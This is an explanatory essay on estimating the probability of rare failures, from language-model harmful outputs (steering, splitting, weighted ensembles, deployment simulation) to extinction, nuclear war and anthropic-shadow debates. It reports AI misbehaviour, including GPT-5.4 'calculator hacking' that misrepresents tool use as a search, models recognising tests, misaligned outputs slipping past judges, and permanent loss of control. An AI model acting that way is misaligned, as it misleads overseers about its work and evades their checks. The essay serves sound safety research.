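The true probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, so 500 answers from the original model would include no harmful ones 95% of the time. The altered model would give about 250 harmful answers in 500. Each is weighted by 0.0002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 4.5% of that value. Direct sampling would need 5 million answers for the same precision.

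Real altered models do worse than this because their weights vary from answer to answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) build altered models by activation steering. They take the average difference between a model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, and add a multiple of it to the model's activations as it writes. To keep the weights from varying too much, they blend the altered model with the original or switch to the original after the first few tokens.

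The method was tested on five small, safety-trained open models with 313 harmful questions, none of them disguised to get around the training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When it sampled tokens according to their probabilities and answered each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions. The altered models gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000.

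That agreement is a weak check for the rarest answers. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 direct samples contain one harmful answer on average, and seeing just one is compatible with any rate between about 0.03 and 5.6 in 10,000.

### Routes that the altered model misses

Suppose the altered model in the example gives answer A half the time but answer B only once in 10,000. The weights become 0.00004 for A and 0.8 for B. In about 95% of runs of 500 answers, B never appears, and the estimate is about 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the true value. In nearly all the other runs, B appears once, and the estimate is about 162 in 100,000, roughly 16 times the true value. The estimate is correct on average over many runs but far off in every single run.

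A run without B also shows no sign of the problem. All its harmful answers have the same weight, so the standard error still appears to be 4.5%. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain more generally, in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, that the altered model hardly ever writes the answers that would reveal the problem.

Activation steering needs examples of the failure, and if the failure is rare enough, nobody has any. Yang and colleagues' own method, iterative unalignment, trains on a substitute signal instead. It retrains the model's weights to make the event more common, and penalizes the altered model for concentrating on a few routes to the event. If the event is that an AI agent gains elevated permissions and then deletes data, the signal might reward just the delete command. The altered model will then also make many attempts to delete data without the permissions,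 which waste samples but do no other harm. A signal that covered only some ways of deleting data would be much worse, because the penalty cannot recover routes that the signal leaves out.

They tested the method on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, using more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion. The events were artificial, such as the appearance of a particular token, so that their true probabilities could be established independently. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the training it required. After training, each estimate on GPT-2 took only 128 samples. About 95% of those estimates were within a factor of 16 of the truth for events rarer than 1 in 10 million. If the estimate is 1 in a billion, the true probability could therefore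 be anywhere from about 1 in 60 million to 1 in 16 billion.

### Splitting

Splitting, also called sequential Monte Carlo, reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. If F is the rare event and F₁, F₂ and so on are milder versions of it, each containing the next, then

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F given the last milder version).

Each factor is large enough to measure with a modest sample. Four factors of 10% make 1 in 10,000.

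Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply this in a method called RARETRAP. One of the failures they study is a response that runs to 20,000 tokens or more, which wastes computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the calculation went as follows:

1. They sent 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the responses had at least 878 tokens.
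2. They varied the 100 prompts behind those responses, keeping a variation only if its response also reached 878 tokens, until they had 1,000 prompts again. The longest tenth now reached 1,719 tokens.
3. They repeated the step from there, and the longest tenth reached 8,118 tokens.
4. They repeated it once more, and 33.5% of the responses reached 20,000 tokens.

The estimate from 3,700 prompts is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or 3.35 in 10,000. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one such response. For GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" effort setting, the estimate is 1.3%.

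RARETRAP needs only prompts and responses, so outsiders can use it on models whose internals are secret. Its weak point is the prompts. RARETRAP uses a small second model to turn random numbers into 40-token strings, which need not form sentences. Eshra and colleagues also tested ten open models and found that changing the second model sometimes changed the result drastically. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the probability of an overlong response was 54.5% with one source of prompts and 0.93% with another. They say their figures are for comparing models under the same prompts, not for estimating how often users would see the failure.

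*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that splits the answer instead of the prompt. The original model starts many answers to one prompt, with weights that add up to 1. At intervals, the method groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It copies answers in groups with few answers and drops some from groups with many, keeping each group's total weight the same. An unfinished answer with a weight of 0.001 might become ten copies with a weight of 0.0001 each, which the model then continues separately. The estimated probability of the event is the total weight of the finished answers that show it.

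The main test estimated how often stories by TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, would turn toxic. For one opening about a mysterious cabinet, direct sampling gave 1.24 in 100,000, based on 13 toxic stories in about a million. Over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, the most accurate version of the new method averaged 1.25 in 100,000. Agreement that close is partly luck, since a count of 13 has a standard error of 28%. Estimates from single runs had a standard deviation of 2.1 in 100,000, which is larger than the average estimate. Direct sampling with the same number of samples would have had a standard deviation of 2.9 in 100,000, so the new method reduced the error about as much as doubling the number of samples would. Liu and colleagues also tested the steering method of Angell and colleagues on this task. Its standard deviation was 3.7 in 100,000, worse than that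 of direct sampling.

Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. Using another story opening, Liu and colleagues first estimated the probability of highly toxic stories, then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples. The steering method's estimate was 3% off for the original threshold, but at the lowest threshold it was 1.2 in 10,000, compared with a reference value of 2.9 in 10,000. Its altered model had learned to generate the most toxic stories at the expense of the milder ones that now also counted. The weighted ensemble estimates were only 1% to 14% off, because the original model had generated every sample.

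### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

An estimate for one prompt may not hold for a reworded version of it. Angell and colleagues had another model reword their harmful questions without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million. For one of 25 rewordings, which asked for the "leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", it was 28%.

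A few prompts can therefore carry most of the risk, and a small test set will probably miss them. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar maxima, offers a way to estimate what lies beyond the worst prompt in a sample. The calculation starts with a failure probability for each test prompt. Let G(x) be the share of prompts whose failure probability is at most x. The chance that at least one of n future prompts exceeds x is then

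1 − G(x)^n.

If x is higher than any failure probability in the sample, G(x) has to be estimated from a curve fitted to the worst prompts. Suppose that out of 1,000 test prompts, 100 have a failure probability above 1 in a million, 10 above 1 in 100,000 and one above 1 in 10,000. Each tenfold rise in the failure probability leaves a tenth as many prompts. If that pattern continues, one prompt in a million has a failure probability above 1 in 10, and a million future prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one such prompt.

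The forecast depends heavily on the pattern continuing. In this example, every tenfold range of failure probability contributes equally to the expected number of failures. About two-thirds of the failures from prompts with a failure probability above 1 in a million would come from those above 1 in 10,000, and the sample contains only one of those. The forecast for all prompts above 1 in a million is three times too high if the pattern breaks off at 1 in 10,000, and too low if the pattern flattens out there.

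Jones and colleagues also needed a failure probability for every test prompt, which takes a lot of computation to estimate by sampling. According to Angell and colleagues, they substituted the probability of one fixed harmful text, which leaves out every other harmful answer to the same prompt. Angell and colleagues used their own estimates instead and tested the forecasts on 7,725 reworded questions. From 30% of the questions, they accurately predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. This was an easy test, because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first and both contained rewordings of the same questions. A forecast from a thousand test prompts to a billion real ones would have to extrapolate to a set a million times as large.

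### Scoring estimates of tiny probabilities

Comparing these methods requires a way to score their errors. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that ordinary squared error hardly registers a mistake about a probability of 1 in a billion. Scores based on ratios do register it, but they become infinite or undefined if a method returns zero. That happens often, because a search for the rare event may find nothing. They propose a penalty for an estimate p when the true probability is q:

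∫ (t − q)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = q to t = p.

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero. The factor q^(α − 2) gives a tenfold error about the same penalty whether the true probability is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion. The exponent α sets how much more an underestimate is penalized than an overestimate. At α = 1.5, the penalties for being ten times too low and ten times too high are roughly equal. At α = 2, the penalty for being ten times too low is almost five times the penalty for being ten times too high.

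The choice of α can change which method performs best. Parulekar and Liu compared their own splitting method with Wu and Hilton's methods on three very small models, for tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. With equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, the splitting method performed best on two models and tied on the third. With α = 2, one of Wu and Hilton's methods performed best because it tends to overestimate.

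An honest estimate minimizes the penalty whatever the value of α, so the score doesn't reward exaggeration, though it penalizes some kinds of inaccuracy more heavily than others. It can rank methods only where the right answer is already known. For these tiny models, the reference values came from about 4.3 billion random inputs per type of text, which yields only about four occurrences of a 1-in-a-billion event. No comparable check exists for an event that rare in a large commercial model.

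### Simulating a release

OpenAI has worked on the other half of the problem, making the test prompts resemble real use. In deployment simulation, developers take users' conversations with an earlier model, remove its last reply, and have the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then counts the failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, looking for 20 kinds of misbehavior. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the rates measured after release.

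Across several models, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When a failure became at least 1.5 times more or less common with a new model, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were not clearly better overall than assuming that nothing would change. They were closer to the actual rate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, and for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed most.

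The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the measured rate was 35.2, or 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors, including this one, to imperfect imitation of the working environment, such as the tools. With a perfect imitation, the change in users' prompts would still have caused errors of up to a factor of about 2.5. A forecast based on a large sample of real prompts can therefore still be badly wrong.

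The simulation largely keeps models from recognizing that they are being tested. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but it gave that label to almost all conversations from some traditional evaluations. The simulation can also reveal unfamiliar failures. An automated search of the simulated replies would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

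Deployment simulation samples directly, so it can't reliably detect very rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a limit of about 1 in 200,000 messages in its experiments. At ChatGPT's 2.5 billion prompts a day, a failure at that rate would occur about 12,500 times daily. The paper also says that a run of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it would be about 10%.

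So far, the methods that estimate probabilities of 1 in a million or less have used fixed or artificial prompts, and the method with realistic prompts has not reached probabilities nearly that low. Angell and colleagues suggest modeling ordinary users' prompts and applying rare-event sampling to them, but leave this to future work. It would be harder than sampling at a fixed prompt, because the search would have to cover both unusual prompts and unusual answers.

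### The output and the harm

Each of these methods estimates the probability that some test flags an output, given a stated source of prompts. The test is often another language model acting as judge, and its mistakes limit how accurate the estimate can be. If the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 1,000, the estimate for a failure with a true probability of 1 in 10,000 will be about 11 in 10,000, and more samples won't correct the error. A judge can also miss harmful answers, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce some that the judge does not recognize.

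The judge also needs a definition to apply. It is fairly easy to check whether an answer contains 20,000 tokens or a delete command, but much harder to check whether advice will lead to a disaster in six months. Estimating the probability of one kind of dangerous answer at 1 in a billion doesn't limit the probability of a kind that nobody has defined.

The source of prompts matters just as much. The 28% for the reworded question applies whenever someone sends that wording, but if hardly anyone does, the wording adds almost nothing to the failure rate in ordinary use.

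Even a perfect estimate would give the probability of an output, which can differ greatly from the probability of harm. If a chatbot gives a usable recipe for a poison once in 10 million replies, most recipients may ignore it, and a few might use it. The model's token probabilities contain no information about how many will use it.

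## Bounds on human extinction and nuclear war from a record without them

Even a catastrophe that has never happened can have a frequency-based bound on its probability, if the hazard is old and steady. Asteroids and volcanoes, for example, have threatened people throughout human history, so every past year counts as a trial. Those years take the place of repeated runs, which developers can do with a chatbot's answers but nobody can do with human history.

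Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculated one. Fossils from Ethiopia show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. If the probability of natural extinction is p in every year, the chance of surviving that long is about

e^(−200,000p).

At p = 1 in 87,000 this is 10%, and at 1 in 14,000 it is less than one in a million. They conclude that the yearly probability is likely to be below the first figure and almost certain to be below the second. The rule of three gives 3/200,000, or about 1 in 67,000. The same formula gives lower bounds if the record starts earlier:

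| Start of the record | Years | Yearly rate with a 10% chance of survival | With a 5% chance | With a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 14,500 |
| Fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 105,000 | 1 in 22,800 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 196,000 | 1 in 42,600 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 869,000 | 1 in 668,000 | 1 in 145,000 |

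The last row is the least convincing because it changes the reference class to the genus *Homo*. The genus has survived for those 2 million years, but species within it, including *Homo erectus* and *Homo habilis*, died out during that time.

Calling the bound "almost certain" also requires a prior, as does any statement about the probability of a rate. After 200,000 years of survival, someone would still take a rate of 1 in 14,000 seriously only if they had initially thought it about a million times more probable than a negligible rate. Hardly anyone has such a prior, so this bound is unusually robust to the choice of prior.

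If the yearly rate varied, the formula limits its average over the period, and the bound holds for the present as long as natural hazards are no worse now than they were on average. Farming, medicine and a worldwide population have probably made most of them less dangerous. Disease is a possible exception, because travel can spread a local outbreak everywhere. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that modern conditions would have to have made natural disease at least 14 times more dangerous for it to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year.

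Extinction rates for other species provide a check on the bound that does not depend on human survival. The highest cited estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 per species per year. This is well below the upper bound for humans, which is consistent with the bound being correct.

### Nuclear war since 1945

No country has attacked another with nuclear weapons in the 81 years since August 1945, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/81, or 3.7%, on the yearly probability of an attack. At that rate, the chance of an attack within the next 20 years would be 53%. The true rate may be far lower, but lowering the bound to 1% a year would require 300 years without an attack, counted from 1945 to 2245.

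Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, starts counting in 1955, when both superpowers had large arsenals. That raises the bound to 4.2%. He estimates the risk of a major nuclear war at about 1% a year, which would give a child born today a less than even chance of living a full life without one. He would accept a risk of 1 in 100 million a year, roughly that of an extinction-level asteroid. At 1% a year, the 81 years since 1945 had a 44% chance of passing without such a war. At 1 in 100 million, they were practically certain to. The record therefore favors the lower rate by little more than 2 to 1, although the rates differ by a factor of a million.

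The danger of nuclear war, unlike the danger from asteroids, has varied enormously from year to year. Hellman thinks that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 probably accounted for more than 10% of the total risk of nuclear war over 66 years. If so, that month was about 80 times as dangerous as the average one. President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the crisis at between one in three and even.

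Hellman still uses a constant rate for the future, because nobody knows when the next crisis will come. But the average risk depends heavily on how often crises occur. Suppose that all the risk comes from crises like the one in 1962, each with a one-in-three chance of war. One crisis in 81 years gives an average risk of 0.4% a year, and one every decade gives 3.3%. Past years without a war are poor evidence about which rate to expect in the coming decades, since alliances, leaders and weapons have changed.

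Hellman gets more information from the record by looking at near misses. He compares each year without nuclear war to a coin toss that landed on tails, and a near miss to a toss in which the coin wobbled on its edge first. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers attacked Soviet submarines without knowing that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. According to a report that emerged in 2002, one captain ordered his crew to arm the torpedo, and another officer talked him out of it. Hellman suggests a probability of around 25% that such an encounter would lead to the weapon's use, partly because one of the two officers wanted to use it.

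Near misses provide a nonzero count for the early steps toward a war, but the count for the last step is still zero. One crisis that ended peacefully gives an upper bound of 95% on the probability that such a crisis leads to war. Hellman's 25% for that step is therefore his judgment, as is much of his 1% a year. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* draws on history, expert opinion and forecasters' predictions, and estimates about 0.38% a year for that narrower event. Both estimates are well below the frequency-based bound, so the bound neither confirms nor contradicts them.

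The bound on natural extinction does not cover extinction through nuclear war. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that one nuclear war in 1,000 would end humanity. Combined with Kennedy's lower odds of war, this assumption puts the chance of extinction in 1962 at 1 in 3,000, almost five times their most cautious bound for natural causes. The one-in-1,000 figure is only an assumption, but we cannot rule it out from 200,000 years without nuclear weapons.

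### Records that only survivors can read

Most nuclear wars would leave survivors to record them, so people could have observed one since 1945. But nobody can observe human extinction in humanity's past, so anyone who checks will find a record without it, whether the yearly risk was 1 in a billion or so high that their ancestors were very unlikely to survive.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that historical estimates of the worst natural risks are too low because only survivors can make them. In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 such histories, 500 have an eruption, and humanity survives in 50 of them. It also survives in the 500 histories without one. An eruption therefore occurs in 50 of the 550 histories with survivors, or 9%, while the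 true probability is 50%, which is 5.5 times as high.

The factor grows as eruptions become deadlier. They conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history for an event that nobody could survive. They expect the bias to affect estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes and nearby stellar explosions to the extent that those estimates rely on traces left on Earth.

They also see signs of the effect in a plot of known craters by size and age, where large recent craters are missing. This is weak evidence, because asteroids at least 5 km across arrive only about once in 6 million years, so even without any selection there would be an 85% chance of finding none in the last million years. A reader who replotted the data in the online discussion *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster* found even less sign of a shadow.

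### The case against the shadow

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the argument leaves out the most informative fact, which is that anyone survived. Suppose that the record covers 22 periods and contains two eruptions, neither of them fatal, and that each eruption had a 90% chance of killing everyone. The observed frequency is 1 in 11 per period. We can compare the hypothesis that this is the true rate with the hypothesis that the true rate is 1 in 2:

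| Evidence | Probability if the rate is 1 in 2 | Probability if the rate is 1 in 11 | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived all 22 periods | 1 in 515,000 | 15% | 79,000 to 1 for the lower rate |
| Exactly two eruptions, given survival | 28% | 1.9% | 15 to 1 for the higher rate |
| Both together | 1 in 1.8 million | 0.28% | about 5,150 to 1 for the lower rate |

The second row is the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, two eruptions are more typical of the dangerous world than of the safer one, but survivors are so rare in the dangerous world that the first row far outweighs the second. On Thomas's reading, Ćirković and colleagues look only at the second row. He compares this to a doctor who reads a test result without considering how common the disease is. The probability of surviving an eruption cancels out of the last row, so the combined odds are the same as for two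 harmless eruptions in 22 periods.

The disagreement is over whether one may count one's own survival as evidence. Thomas illustrates it with people who eat a Mediterranean diet. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians on the diet, the fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack is almost no evidence about the diet's effects. If the researcher chose ten young people on the diet at random and all of them reached 100, that would be strong evidence for it. Under the shadow argument, humanity is like the first group, as if someone had selected it because it survived. Thomas thinks the second group may be the better comparison.

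To support this, Thomas imagines a Martian who studies Earth's volcanoes and would have existed however often they erupted. She could have found a dead planet, so survivorship does not affect her conclusions, and she should estimate a rate close to the observed frequency. A human with the same facts about Earth differs from her only in knowing "I am the human" instead of "I am the Martian". Thomas sees no reason why that difference should change the estimated eruption rate.

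His argument itself assumes that people match their expectations to known chances in the ordinary way, even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. This conflicts with some theories, which start from someone who does not yet know who they are or when they live, and treat finding this out as evidence for worlds with fewer people. Thomas prefers to keep the ordinary rule and accept whatever it implies for people with no idea who they are. That seems reasonable, because otherwise we would have to know how a coin toss affects the future population before we could say that heads has a probability of one half.

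Rejecting his assumption is not enough to save the shadow, however. Rose (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post that shares the paper's title, started a discussion in which one reader worked through a simple case. A world lasts at most two years, and the risk of extinction after the first is equally likely to be 1 in 2 or 1 in 10. Someone alive in the second year should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to

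(0.5 × 0.5)/(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 36%.

The two best-known rules for reasoning about one's own existence both give 36% here, though they disagree about many other puzzles. When another reader added a second planet with its own risk, one of the rules gave 38.5%, still well below 50%. To leave the probability at 50%, one would have to compare oneself only with people at the same stage of their civilization's history. The readers could not find anyone who had argued for doing that.

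Even *A Pin and a Balloon*, which accepts the anthropic shadow, finds that this effect shortens Earth's expected habitable future by only a factor of 10 to 100 in most plausible cases, which would leave millions of years. Its greater concern is that a natural catastrophe is overdue and that a small human action could set it off, as a pin bursts an overinflated balloon. If Thomas is right, a long record without a catastrophe is no reason to think one is overdue.

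Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their own bound for the effect before Thomas wrote. They assumed that after humans appeared, some further step, such as language or science, had to happen before anyone could study the record. If that step can happen at any time with a constant probability, the bias has a ceiling. However improbable the step, the chance of the record becomes at most

e^(−200,000p) × (1 + 200,000p),

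which is also the formula for a test that allows one failure. The bound of 1 in 87,000 rises to about 1 in 51,000, and the bound of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. The reason is that in a very dangerous world, the few species that develop science must do so quickly, so they find a short record behind them. A record of 200,000 years is therefore informative even to survivors.

The bound disappears only if science always takes close to 200,000 years to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. Thomas thinks the bound would hold even then, because a species that took 200,000 years to develop science has still survived that long. The dispute therefore matters little for natural extinction unless one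 rejects Thomas's argument and also believes that science takes a nearly fixed time.

### The date of Earth's formation

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, accept the survivorship problem and look for evidence unaffected by it. They consider catastrophes that would destroy a whole planet or more. The hardest to bound is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. It would spread at the speed of light, so no one could see it coming or observe it elsewhere.

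Tegmark and Bostrom use the date of Earth's formation to estimate how often catastrophes destroy regions of space. If these catastrophes were common, few regions would last long enough to produce late planets, so most observers would live on early ones. Suppose that, without catastrophes, half of all habitable planets would form 5 billion years after the Big Bang and half after 9 billion, and that a region survives a further time t with probability e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time between catastrophes. If τ is 1 billion years, only about 2% of observers live on late planets. If it is 10 billion years, about 40% do. Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is evidence against a short τ. Using a realistic estimate of when planets form, Tegmark and Bostrom conclude with 95% confidence that τ is at least 2.5 billion years, and with 99.9% confidence that it is at least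 1.1 billion.

The physicist Adrian Kent objected in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that this argument works only if the catastrophe could have struck before the planet existed. An asteroid that passes through an empty region does no harm to a planet that forms there later. If planets face a danger only after they form, early and late planets have the same chance of lasting long enough for observers to evolve, so the formation date is not evidence about the danger. Kent is right about most of the catastrophes on Tegmark and Bostrom's list. The exception is vacuum decay, which would also prevent later planets from forming. Tegmark and Bostrom have separate evidence about several of the others, such as the fact that no planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole.

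By Thomas's reasoning, the argument from Earth's age was unnecessary. Our region of space has gone 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay, so the rule of three directly gives a τ of at least about 4.6 billion years, a stronger bound than the 2.5 billion years from that argument.

Tegmark and Bostrom say that their bound does not apply to human-made disasters in general, but they make an exception for particle accelerators. Some people had feared that collisions in these machines could destroy the Earth. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature, and according to a safety report that Tegmark and Bostrom cite, any such disaster would be at least 1,000 times more frequent in nature than in accelerators. A natural rate below 1 in a billion per year therefore implies a risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion. Kent replied that on the report's most cautious assumptions the ratio is only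 10, which would raise the bound to 1 in 10 billion. The same reasoning can bound the risk from other new technologies if similar events have already happened many times in nature, but nuclear standoffs have no natural counterpart.

### Extrapolating from smaller events

Some catastrophes have smaller versions that people can count. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected estimates that asteroids at least 1 km across hit the Earth about once in 500,000 years, and ones at least 5 km across about once in 6 million. Raising the minimum size fivefold makes impacts 12 times rarer. If this pattern continues, asteroids at least 10 km across hit about once in 17 million years. Two points cannot show whether it continues, but astronomers can also count asteroids in space, and that count doesn't depend on humans having survived past impacts.

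For asteroids, this result is much stronger than the bound from human survival. If an asteroid must be at least 5 km across to end humanity, asteroids contribute at most 1 in 6 million to the yearly probability of extinction, about 70 times less than the survival bound of 1 in 87,000. But the survival bound covers all steady natural hazards at once, including ones nobody has thought of.

Estimates for volcanoes are much less certain. One study estimates that an eruption of at least 1,000 cubic kilometers happens every 1.1 million years on average, and another estimates every 17,000 years. The more often these eruptions happen, the more of them humans have survived, and the lower the upper bound on the chance that one ends humanity. That bound is 22% if humans have lived through about 12, as the second estimate implies, but 95% if they have lived through only one, as the first allows.

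In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt counted 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, which implies a chance of about 2% a year. All were wars, famines or epidemics. Above that size, he found that frequency is roughly inversely proportional to the share of people killed, so the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% is about 0.2% a year, or 5% over 25 years.

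Steinhardt does not extend this pattern to extinction, where it would give an absurd result. A catastrophe that killed everyone would have a yearly probability of 1 in 5,000, so about 40 extinctions would have been expected in humanity's 200,000 years. The pattern must therefore fail somewhere below 100%, at least for the conditions in which people lived for most of that time. It also fails for small catastrophes. Events that killed at least 0.1% of people should have occurred at a rate of 20% a year, but the recorded rate is only 8%, perhaps because historians missed many of the smaller ones.

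The same difficulty arises with wars alone. *Can a war cause human extinction?*, a forum post that extrapolates from yearly war deaths, gives 17.8 million combatant deaths for the Second World War, or 0.8% of the world's population in 1939. Extinction would require a loss more than 100 times as large, and the population still grew by almost 5% during the war. One critic objected that the years are not independent trials, since a major war lasts several years.

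A larger problem is that a bigger war may kill in a different way. A 10 km asteroid does the same kind of damage as a 1 km asteroid, but with more energy. A nuclear war could also cause a worldwide famine by blocking sunlight, which no number of conventional battles would do, so the death tolls of past wars are weak evidence of how far the curve extends. Steinhardt makes a similar allowance for new technology when he adds 10 percentage points for AI to his 5% forecast for the next 25 years. His count contains no catastrophes caused by AI, so he bases the addition on traits AI shares with past causes of catastrophe, such as the ability to copy itself.

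## Why a one-off catastrophe from a new AI system has no frequency-based bound

Humans have lived with asteroids for 200,000 years and with nuclear weapons for 81, but a new AI system has no track record on the day it starts running. The records of earlier systems may not help estimate its risk if the danger comes from something none of them could do.

A one-off catastrophe is one with no earlier instance, after which nobody could run the same situation again. Human extinction is the obvious case, and a permanent loss of control over AI systems would be another. The argument that counting cannot limit the probability of such an event has four premises:

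1. A frequency-based bound needs past trials that are exchangeable with the case at hand.
2. Before anyone uses a new system, it has no trials.
3. Trials of earlier, weaker systems do not count if the danger depends on abilities those systems lacked.
4. The catastrophe would end or transform the series of trials, so nobody could accumulate a count of such events.

With no trials, the chance of seeing no catastrophes is (1 − p)^0, which equals 1 for every p. Seeing none is therefore consistent with any failure rate, so the 95% upper bound on p is 100%.

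The formula also gives an upper bound of 100% for a toaster of a new design. This bound doesn't imply that the toaster will probably explode, or that a new AI system will probably cause a catastrophe. A record of zero trials is as consistent with a probability of 1 in a trillion as with 99%. People trust the new toaster because they have seen other toasters, so the argument about AI depends on which other cases can count as evidence.

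### The reference class problem

The reference class is the set of past cases that an analyst treats as the same kind as the case in question. Broad (1937) discusses the example of Mr. Smith, who turned 40 that year. He is an English man, an English human being and a European human being, and the share of people who survive from 40 to 41 differs between those classes. He belongs equally to all three, so the statistics give several probabilities that he will reach 41. John Venn wrote about this problem in 1866, and philosophers still quote Hans Reichenbach's 1949 description of it.

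In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, Richard von Mises restricted probability theory to mass phenomena and repetitive events, such as games of chance. Under that restriction, as Broad notes and von Mises accepted, the probability that Mr. Smith will reach 41 has no meaning. The probability that a particular AI system will cause a catastrophe has no meaning either, so it can't be called high or low. But the same restriction also rules out a probability of losing Challenger on its next flight, and NASA badly needed an estimate of that.

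A looser definition of probability does not remove the difficulty. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that essentially every interpretation of probability has its own version of the reference class problem, and that conditional probability is the basic kind. A statistician can state the chance that John Smith will live to 61 given that he is a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, but not his unconditional chance of living to 61. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) claims that a physical theory can determine the correct class, though people may have no practical way to identify it.

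Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, denies that the reference class problem is really a problem. On this account, every probability is the output of some prediction method, and a method is useful if its predictions are calibrated, meaning that the probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. Suppose an insurer gives each of 1,000 people a 2% chance of dying this year, and 20 of them die. The predictions were calibrated, and the insurer could set its premiums without knowing which 20 would die. Another insurer might sort the same people into different classes and also be calibrated. Höltgen concludes that we can choose a method we expect to be calibrated on the cases we care about.

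Insurers can rely on calibration because they make thousands of predictions. A single prediction of 10% is off by 0.1 if the event does not occur and by 0.9 if it does, so it can't be calibrated by itself. Höltgen accepts that calibration is too much to hope for when someone makes only a few grave decisions, though good calibration in the past gives some reason to expect a small error. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* similarly argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case.

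Premise 1 requires past cases to be alike only in whatever affects the event, as with software inputs. Insurers can therefore manage without exact matches, and they have checked their beliefs about what affects the event against later results many times.

A partial match can also justify giving old trials partial weight, as with the driverless car that moved from winter to summer. But that weight was a judgment, so the resulting bound does not come only from counting. Premise 1 is therefore close to a definition, and the dispute is over whether anything in the history of AI satisfies it.

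### Billions of safe requests

Premise 2, that a new system has no trials, becomes false almost immediately. Developers test a model before its release, and a popular chatbot answers billions of requests within days. If each request is a trial, n is so large that the bound is very small.

That bound covers the catastrophe if each request carries its own small chance of disaster, because each request is then a separate trial. But a dangerous disposition could instead be a lasting property of the model, which training either produced or did not. In that case training was the only trial, and each request is another observation of its result.

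For example, driving a car without a crash provides no evidence about whether its airbag will inflate, no matter how many miles it goes, because nothing has triggered the airbag.

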